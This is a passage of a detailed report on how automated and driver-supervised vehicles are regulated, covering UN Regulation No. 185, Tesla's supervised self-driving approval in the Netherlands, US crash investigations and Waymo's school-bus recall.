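Such limits suit a motorway, where pedestrians are normally absent and cars endanger each other in only a few ways. Nobody has a similar formula for a crouching firefighter or a police officer's wave. Regulation No. 185 applies to any road the manufacturer chooses as its domain, so it relies less on strict tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the new rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation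 still contains a few numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table on fallback.

With a fixed limit, two authorities testing the same car should reach the same verdict. But a manufacturer may tune the system to the listed tests, and a pass then shows little about other cases.

### The competent and careful driver

The new rules replace most fixed limits with a general requirement that the ADS be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Carmakers and consumer advocates in the United States object that this benchmark cannot be measured as written. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants performance metrics for particular scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) calls the comparison a sound general idea but says it needs objective criteria before manufacturers can certify against it.

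The draft guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method, but the manufacturer must explain how it determined the level of such a driver and how it took national differences into account. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two types of method, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. Neither is considered better, and a manufacturer may combine them.

The choice can determine whether a car passes. Guidance in Regulation No. 157 includes a reference driver for motorway cut-ins, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 metres per second squared. On the city street, this driver would need about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h and would hit a firefighter who appeared 25 metres ahead. A manufacturer that used this model could argue that even a competent driver could not have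 avoided the collision.

A behaviour-based method might start the comparison earlier, because many careful drivers slow down when they see flashing lights, before anyone has stepped into the road. At 30 km/h, the same driver needs only about 17 metres to stop and does not hit the firefighter. Under this second comparison, a taxi that approaches at 50 km/h fails even if it brakes perfectly. To pass, its network has to recognise the fire engine as a reason for caution, as well as detect the person.

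Manufacturers can also use crash statistics for comparison, but these cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. About three in ten road deaths in the United States happen in crashes with a drunk driver. A manufacturer that compares its taxi with the raw national average is therefore comparing it with a group that is less careful than the rules require. The draft guidance calls for care in selecting and interpreting such data but sets no formula.

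Two other duties are stricter than the benchmark: the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions", and the system must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance objects that no driver could guarantee the first, given blocked sensors, unpredictable people and the laws of physics. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a car can be in a collision without causing it. In the example, however, people may disagree about whether the taxi caused the collision by arriving at 50 km/h. The Alliance also points out that American states and towns write their own traffic rules, often in terms that call for judgement, and it doubts that anyone could maintain a separate software version for every jurisdiction.

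### How many miles would prove it

A simpler test would be to drive the taxis until the numbers show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The trouble is the distance this takes. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

e<sup>−rn</sup>.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs to test over a distance n long enough that a system with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a fatal crash. Setting that chance, e<sup>−rn</sup>, equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / r, or about 3/r, since ln(20) is 2.996.

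In the United States, about 1.2 people died on the roads for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. Treating each death as a separate crash, r is 0.000000012 and the required distance is

3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles.

Early federal estimates for 2025 are closer to 1.1, which raises the distance to about 270 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need more than eleven years to reach even 250 million, assuming it has no fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the distance to about 4.7/r, or 395 million miles, even if the fleet's car was not to blame.

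The result would also show only that the taxi is no worse than the average driver. If drunk driving accounted for three in ten deaths but hardly any of the miles, a careful driver's death rate would be 30% lower, and showing that the taxi is no worse than a careful driver would take about 360 million miles. Rates also differ between city streets and motorways, so the comparison should use the rate for the kind of road the taxi drives on.

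Learned components make testing harder because a company cannot simply add the miles driven before a retraining to those driven after it. A company that releases a new version every few months could drive for decades without completing the test for any version.

This is the main reason regulators turn to safety cases. A safety case can combine several kinds of weaker evidence, including data on events that happen more often than deaths. If a fleet has one hard-braking event per 10,000 miles, engineers can detect a change after hundreds of thousands of miles. They must then argue that fewer such events mean fewer deaths, an assumption that could be false. A safety case therefore substitutes reasoning that an assessor has to judge for the missing 250 million miles of evidence.

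Large fleets can later provide data to check that reasoning. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. If all of them ran the same software and each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 250 million miles in a little over five months. They belong to several companies, so no single software version covers nearly that distance in that time, but monitoring after approval can still produce evidence that no test before approval could. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged, because a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of crashes alone.

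### What the rules require of learned components

The regulation's drafters aimed for rules that are "performance based and technology neutral", so the same benchmark applies whether a programmer wrote a component or engineers trained it. The regulation sets no permitted miss rate for a pedestrian-detection network and no minimum size for its training set. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) welcomes this approach because the rules specify what the system must achieve and leave the choice of sensors and algorithms to the manufacturer. However, the draft global regulation included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. In December 2025 the associations of carmakers (OICA) and suppliers (CLEPA) proposed clarifying it, in a submission listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

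Because the regulation is technology-neutral, the authority can find out how the manufacturer trained and tested the network only as far as the safety case and the audit cover it. If the manufacturer's argument rests on the behaviour of the whole car, details such as who annotated the images may never come up. A standard like ISO/PAS 8800 can help an assessor decide what to ask for.

WP.29 has discussed AI separately for several years. At a GRVA session in 2022, the French expert raised concerns about transparency, saying that authorities need to be able to check that an AI system works properly, or people will have no basis for trusting it. FIA favoured narrow AI and supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and called this position conservative. A 2023 draft resolution defined terms and listed uses of AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it recommended that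 manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment.

An informal working group on AI now continues this work. It is collecting literature on regulated safety systems that use AI, agreeing on terms and listing uses. The group works outside the ADS rules because a learned component may also appear in systems covered by other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it plans to submit its reference document to WP.29 in June 2027. That is about five months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect.

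On retraining, the position has been clear since 2022. GRVA's view was that a new version of AI software that matters for type approval is itself subject to approval. The carmakers' representative supported this, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records. The procedure comes from UN Regulation No. 156, which has governed software updates since 2021. Suppose engineers retrain the taxi's network because it missed people in reflective coats:

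1. The manufacturer records the new version under an identification number, so that an inspector can tell which software a car is running.
2. It assesses whether the update affects anything the authority approved. A new pedestrian network plainly does.
3. It applies to the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, with evidence about the changed system.
4. It then sends the update to the cars in a safe way, for example only when they are parked, and with a plan for an update that fails halfway.

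These steps work only for a frozen network, since one that keeps learning in the car never produces a version that anyone could submit.

It is hard to decide how large a change to a certified system must be before the authority reviews it again. Under the 2023 draft resolution, an update should not "significantly" modify a certified function without renewed certification. Engineers can often show that a change to hand-written code for a warning lamp does not affect the brakes, but retraining a neural network can alter millions of parameters at once. The retrained network may detect more people in reflective coats and fewer on crutches while its average score stays the same. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has listed update thresholds as a subject for later work. A separate GRVA proposal would add software identification and update provisions to all relevant regulations in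 its field.

### Override, takeover and remote orders

Regulation No. 157 sets precise rules for how drivers interact with automated lane-keeping systems. The driver overrides the system by braking harder than it does, or by turning the wheel with more than a set force, a threshold that prevents accidental takeovers. After asking the driver to take over, the system normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

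Regulation No. 185 also allows features with a fallback user, and such a feature must check that the user is ready before it hands over the driving. One check is whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area", in the wording listed by GlobalAutoRegs. This can detect a user who is still reading, but not one who looks at the fire engine without understanding what is going on. As with pedestrians, the check may depend on a learned component, in this case one that estimates where a person is looking from images of the face.

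A gap in these provisions emerged within months. On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the ADS should cancel a handover and bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If the user started the handover, the ADS could also go back to driving as before. The proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would cover a user who presses the button to take over, then drops a phone and bends down to find it, when completing the handover would leave nobody driving.

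Features without a fallback user must handle such situations alone. An earlier version of the draft guidance suggested that they could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE International proposed a correction in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). With or without a fallback user, a vehicle that leaves its domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules on the way. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it must end at a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights. The regulation sets out when the vehicle must do this but leaves the manoeuvre to the manufacturer, so one taxi may stop in its lane where another would pull over.

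If nobody is aboard, someone may need to end the journey remotely, and the rules provide for this. The remote command cannot simply switch off the software, because a moving vehicle would then have no driver. The ADS must stop the vehicle itself, which it can do only if the components it needs are still working. Consumer Reports wants American incident reports to show whether remote staff were assisting or driving at the time, because regulators otherwise cannot tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software.

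The police can also intervene. After a collision, the vehicle must remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the rule depends on an agent arriving soon, but that response times vary widely in parts of the United States. A car that waits in a live lane could cause a second crash, but one that drives off may drag an injured person with it, as a driverless taxi did in San Francisco in 2023. Remaining stationary is the safer rule when the system cannot tell whether someone is underneath.

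Traffic law in most countries also obliges drivers to follow an officer's signals at other times, so the duty to obey traffic rules includes following those signals. They are difficult to recognise because a network has to tell a police officer waving traffic through from a pedestrian waving to a friend, and mistaking either for the other could be dangerous. Manufacturers may send such scenes to remote staff.

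### China's mandatory standard and the Xiaomi crash

China's representative told GRVA in January that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation, a mandatory standard, is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It requires the system to give way when the user takes control.

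The standard follows a crash that made driving automation a public issue in China. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province where roadworks had closed part of the carriageway. Three university students died. According to a timeline Xiaomi published from the car's data, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h.

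The driver thus intervened, as an override duty allows, but it did not help. At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres per second, so the warning came about 60 to 130 metres before the barrier. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop, so even a warning at 130 metres left almost no time to hesitate. A right to override is useful only if the human learns of the danger early enough to act, which in this case depended on how soon the system detected the roadworks.

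The SU7's system was driver-supervised and the driver was responsible throughout, so neither Regulation No. 185 nor its Chinese counterpart would have covered the crash. It is relevant because an ADS may encounter similar roadworks while its fallback user is not watching the road, and a takeover request three seconds before impact would then be useless.

### How much depends on the authority

The strongest complaint about the new rules is that they leave much to the judgment of manufacturers and authorities. The manufacturer defines the domain, chooses a reading of "competent and careful" and structures the argument. The authority then decides whether the argument is convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the text does not define when validation is "sufficient" or what counts as a pass or a fail for a "behavioral competency". Two authorities could disagree about the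 same taxi given the same evidence.

Mutual recognition makes this more serious. When Switzerland asked in January which authorities the competence requirements apply to, the British representative answered that the requirements cover the authority that grants an approval, not those that receive it. A manufacturer may therefore seek approval from the most lenient competent authority, and other countries have to accept that authority's judgement. Carmakers doubt that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess an ADS in all the complex situations it may meet.

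In the United States, no authority would review the safety case before sale unless the law changed. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could then become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA calls for review by independent third parties, public summaries of safety cases and an international database of incidents. Carmakers reply that American law requires standards in objective terms, and that a rule about a company's internal processes sets no minimum level of safety. They have a point about the law, but if objective limits for city driving do not yet exist, rejecting process rules as well would mean the regulator had to wait for crashes before acting.

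Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". His claim is reasonable for the written requirements, which are broader than those of Regulation No. 157 and cover the company as well as the car. Whether it holds in practice depends on how well assessors review safety cases. A fixed test can reveal that a network misses construction workers only if the test's author thought to include them. An assessor under Regulation No. 185 can ask about them but might not think to do so.

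WP.29 hopes to narrow the differences with its guidance document, which explains the requirements and the evidence for them but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that GRVA planned for WP.29 to discuss the document in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. Some governments wanted it sooner, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The drafting group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, and its later tasks include a review of mutual recognition. Regulation No. 185 should take effect on 30 January 2027, and Guichard told AFP that a few manufacturers are already "in the starting blocks". The first applications may therefore reach authorities before they have agreed on how to interpret the rules.

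## Tesla's driver-supervised system in Europe and the United States

Tesla sells a driver-supervised system that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets while a human watches the road. Its American name is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Since October 2026 Tesla has called it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Much of the system is learned, and regulators accept it because a person supervises it. Their reasoning amounts to this argument:

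1. The learned system will sometimes make a dangerous mistake.
2. The driver will notice.
3. The driver will have time to correct it.
4. The car and driver together are therefore safe enough.

The first premise is uncontroversial, but the second and third are disputed. European authorities examine the evidence on those two before a system is sold, while American authorities mostly examine it after crashes.

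### What Tesla says is learned

When the Dutch approval came, Tesla described the system as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", according to Electrek (2026). According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, from early 2024, a single neural network trained end to end on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. "End to end" means that training covers the whole path from camera images to driving decisions. Most other companies combine several kinds of sensor, but Tesla relies primarily on cameras and AI, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*.

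This design removes some of the checks possible with a system like SMIRK. SMIRK's developers could count how often the pedestrian network missed someone, because detection and braking were separate steps. An end-to-end network may drive too close to a firefighter without producing any intermediate output that an engineer could mark as wrong. A car that depends on cameras also has no laser scanner to catch what they miss, so the driver has to be the second check.

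### Monitoring, warnings and override under Regulation No. 171

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, sets the type-approval requirements for driver-supervised systems. According to its introduction, a system may fail to recognise some conditions and may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate" for the incomplete compliance with traffic rules.

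The car must therefore check that the driver is engaged by monitoring hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car gives distinct warnings, and if the driver does not respond, it must stop. But UNECE acknowledges in the same introduction that this monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", such as daydreaming.

Warnings also come only after the driver's attention has lapsed. Monitoring can discourage drivers from looking away, but a warning may come too late to help with a particular hazard.

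The driver can override the system with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission, and the system must never limit the driver's ability to intervene. There is no handover period like the one at Level 3, because the driver is always responsible.

The regulation's requirements have three strengths. "Shall" means that the system must always comply, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it cannot. "Shall be designed to" applies where an assessor can judge the design more easily than the performance. The last two give a manufacturer some room where a learned component's output varies, and leave more to the assessor's judgement. A small change in light or position between two test runs can lead a learned system to make a different manoeuvre, so one successful run is weak evidence of compliance. A proposal of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs,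 would clarify how testers should treat the repeatability of such "non-rule-based" algorithms.

The drafters also warn that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, and may even mistake it for full automation. In the introduction, they therefore advise manufacturers against using marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading.

### The exemption and the Dutch decision

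Tesla's system does not fully comply with Regulation No. 171. In January 2026 the United Nations working party GRVA endorsed wider rules, under which a car may start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The rules would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC considers even these rules risky, and in a letter to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it objected that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond them.

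Tesla therefore used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that the article lets a member state approve, as an exception, technology that harmonised rules don't yet cover. The manufacturer must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, although other member states may recognise it. The European Commission then prepares a decision for the whole EU, on which the member states vote.

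RDW granted this provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes the evidence:

- RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather.
- The assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system.
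- RDW compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that did not.
- Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

Comparing the system with recent Teslas is better than comparing it with the average car, because this largely removes the advantage of newer brakes and airbags, but the result still depends on who was driving. The testing programme also included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs, according to Electrek, but these are little evidence of how an owner supervises the car after six months of uneventful commuting. RDW has not published how often drivers had to intervene during the tests, the figure most relevant to the argument.

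RDW's conditions concern the driver more than the network. RDW said in its April statement that the driver may take both hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and whether the driver's hands are available, and a persistently inattentive driver temporarily loses access to the system. Tesla must report monthly, instead of yearly as is normal, on the system in use. RDW can respond by investigating further or taking measures against Tesla.

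RDW credits the monitoring for much of the system's safety. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of the strict monitoring, but in June it said only "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

RDW also said in its June statement that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the approved system "without any relevant incidents". It does not define "relevant". If the word means fatal crashes, the figure is weak evidence, because even at the American death rate only about 0.2 deaths would be expected over that distance. The record is much more impressive if minor collisions also count as relevant.

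### The dispute over Tesla's data

Reuters reported in June that researchers thought Tesla had overstated the system's safety in its Dutch application. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*. On 16 June the transport minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that RDW had not based its assessment on the disputed figures. A member asked whether he had read the figures himself, according to the record of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Karremans answered that his ministry had the assessment, but that he had not gone through all of the billions of data points it involved.

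RDW then denied that Tesla had misled it, saying it had relied partly on Tesla's data and had also tested independently, as NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* reports. Both accounts can be true if the disputed statistics were separate from the data RDW used. Outsiders cannot check whether they were, because RDW treats some material as commercially sensitive.

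### Recognition by other countries and the EU vote

By early November nine other countries had recognised the Dutch approval: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy later recognised it too. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, counted twelve recognitions on 2 December, while Reuters reported "nearly a dozen".

These decisions are not fully independent. Belgium had access to all of RDW's test data and ran only a shortened test phase, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026). That saves work, but other countries could inherit a flaw in the Dutch assessment. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was more cautious and said in June that it was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions.

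The larger countries obtained changes. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. After Germany and Tesla reached an agreement in October, RDW approved a maximum of 10%, and the margin resets to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) calculates that this lowers the highest speed drivers can set on a French motorway from 195 to 143 km/h.

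The change also affects the third premise. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the old setting allowed 75 km/h in theory. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 62 metres to stop from that speed, but only 40 metres from 55 km/h. According to Jakobi, Tesla also made the attention warnings earlier and now requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

The EU committee is due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, once among the sharpest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the proposal fails, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions of it end after six months.

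### The American recall and investigations

Tesla needed no approval to release the system in the United States. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, a European authority tests every update before Tesla ships it and can refuse it, while American drivers get new features first. RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable, so American crashes do not directly show how the European software performs. Those crashes provide more information about how people supervise the system.

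In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because of Autopilot, an older and simpler driver-supervised system. The road safety agency NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing its steering function. Tesla disagreed but agreed to a free software update that added more prominent warnings, more checks on drivers' attention, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

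NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fourteen people died in these 211 crashes. The agency also identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for ten seconds or more. The sample includes only crashes, so it leaves out the times when a driver corrected the system soon enough to prevent one, but it does show that drivers sometimes fail to act even when they have enough time.

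In the same month, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to assess whether the recall had worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The inquiry was still open in October 2025.

That month NHTSA began to investigate FSD itself, in about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. These reports included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. By December 2025 the count of violations had risen to at least 80. These counts don't show how often FSD commits violations, because many drivers who correct a mistake never report it. The agency is also examining whether drivers had any warning of these manoeuvres or enough time to respond. CNA reported in April 2026 that FSD still faced federal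 investigations.

### Whether the driver notices in time

The best-documented failure of human supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber was testing an automated driving system (ADS), but the employee at the wheel had the same task as a Tesla driver, which was to watch the road and intervene if needed.

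The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time it changed the label, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

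The employee had been looking down towards a phone until about one second before the crash. In 5.6 seconds the car covered about 110 metres. A driver with the reaction time and braking assumed above could have stopped in 57 metres, so noticing Herzberg three seconds before impact would have been enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The third premise therefore held in Tempe, but the second did not. The NTSB blamed the employee's distraction, as well as Uber's poor oversight and failure to guard against complacency.

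Camera monitoring should catch a driver who looks down for five seconds, but it may not help with drivers who watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, describes a test-track study in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable system. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not react. Reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 participants (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm in an experiment, so the share could be lower on a real road.

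Drivers also adapt to the warnings, so a fall in warnings doesn't necessarily mean they are paying more attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles they received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and warnings that escalated became 64% less frequent between the first week and the last. The drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learned how long they could look away before they had to touch the wheel. The study was small, and the system was older than the one RDW approved.

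If drivers pay less attention as the system improves, better software may not make the car safer. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. If engineers reduce the system's mistakes to one every 10,000 kilometres, but the driver now corrects only 9 out of 10, one mistake still goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres.

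Tesla replies that the car and driver together have a good safety record. In late 2025 it claimed that cars using FSD in North America drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The comparison isn't fair, because the average includes older cars and drivers choose when to use FSD. A fair comparison with a similar result would answer much of the criticism, since what matters in the end is how often cars crash with the driver and system working together. RDW's comparison with other recent Teslas avoids the problem of older cars, but RDW has not published the results.

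The monthly Dutch reports could provide better evidence, and the French transport ministry has asked Tesla for enhanced monitoring on French roads. The data would have to include late interventions as well as crashes, and separate new users from drivers with months of practice, to test the second premise.

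## Waymo under United States federal law

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody behind the wheel. Their automated driving system (ADS) is at Level 4, so, unlike Teslas, they have no driver to correct the software's mistakes. Even so, federal law doesn't require either company to get its software approved before release.

### How the cars reach the road

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as lamps, brakes, stability control and rear visibility. None of the standards includes a test of whether software can drive. In a regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA acknowledges that the United States has no uniform way to assess the safety of vehicles with an automated driving system.

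Waymo's cars include the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car with a steering wheel and pedals. A car with these controls can meet federal safety standards as built, in which case Waymo needs no federal permission to let its software drive. The states control licensing, registration and traffic law, and some add their own conditions.

Zoox, a Waymo competitor owned by Amazon, needed a federal exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and cannot meet standards that assume a driver. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year for two years. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first such exemption for the commercial use of purpose-built robotaxis. The missing controls led to a federal review that Waymo's software never had to pass, although the software matters at least as much to pedestrians' safety.

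Fewer designs may need exemptions in future. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to drop the lighting standard's unnecessary requirements for manual controls and warning lights in vehicles with an ADS.

Once vehicles are in service, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

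A crash-reporting order does not cover dangerous driving that doesn't result in a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the agency's investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

### Why the cars passed stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

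Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then move off to clear the way.

Waymo did not say in the filing whether the new prediction method used machine learning, though developers commonly use neural networks for this task. Either way, the case shows that changing one component can make an unchanged one dangerous. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average. The cars had detected the buses and reacted to them, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have found nothing wrong.

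| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new version, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September. |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars. |
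| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles. |

Counts of the incidents vary by source and date. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district, using cameras on its buses, had documented 19 illegal passes by late November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January and that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Some incidents may not have led to citations, and some may not have been caused by the defect Waymo identified.

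The school district could only ask Waymo to stop. In November it asked the company to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. An NHTSA official then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

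### A recall after the repair

Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled cars and had finished updating them 15 days before it decided on the recall, so it had no other owners to notify and no updates left to install. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer for a new part.

The filing also shows how a recall form made for parts applies to driving behaviour. Waymo entered "N/A" for the part number, named no federal standard that the cars had violated, and described the defect by what the cars did on the road. It put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%, since every car running a faulty software release has the fault.

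Waymo's remedy was another version of the software, which no longer prioritizes avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo wrote that it had successfully validated the fix, but gave no test results in the filing. It did not need NHTSA's approval before installing the new version. Under the United Nations rules for type approval, a manufacturer must apply to the authority before sending out an update that affects something the authority approved.

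The recall still put the cause on public record and committed Waymo to a remedy that NHTSA could later examine. Waymo has since said it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

### Incidents after the remedy

Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses in Austin at least four more times between the November update and 23 January 2026, CBS News reports in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own inquiry that day. Lung and Carlson (2026) explain in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB cannot enforce safety rules, but companies typically adopt its recommendations.

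The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

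The car's conduct matched the description in the recall, but the immediate cause was different. The car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information. Changing how the software ranks priority vehicles would not prevent that. Waymo could instead improve the assistants' training or the images they see, or program the car to remain stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The last option would sometimes leave a car waiting needlessly, for example behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm.

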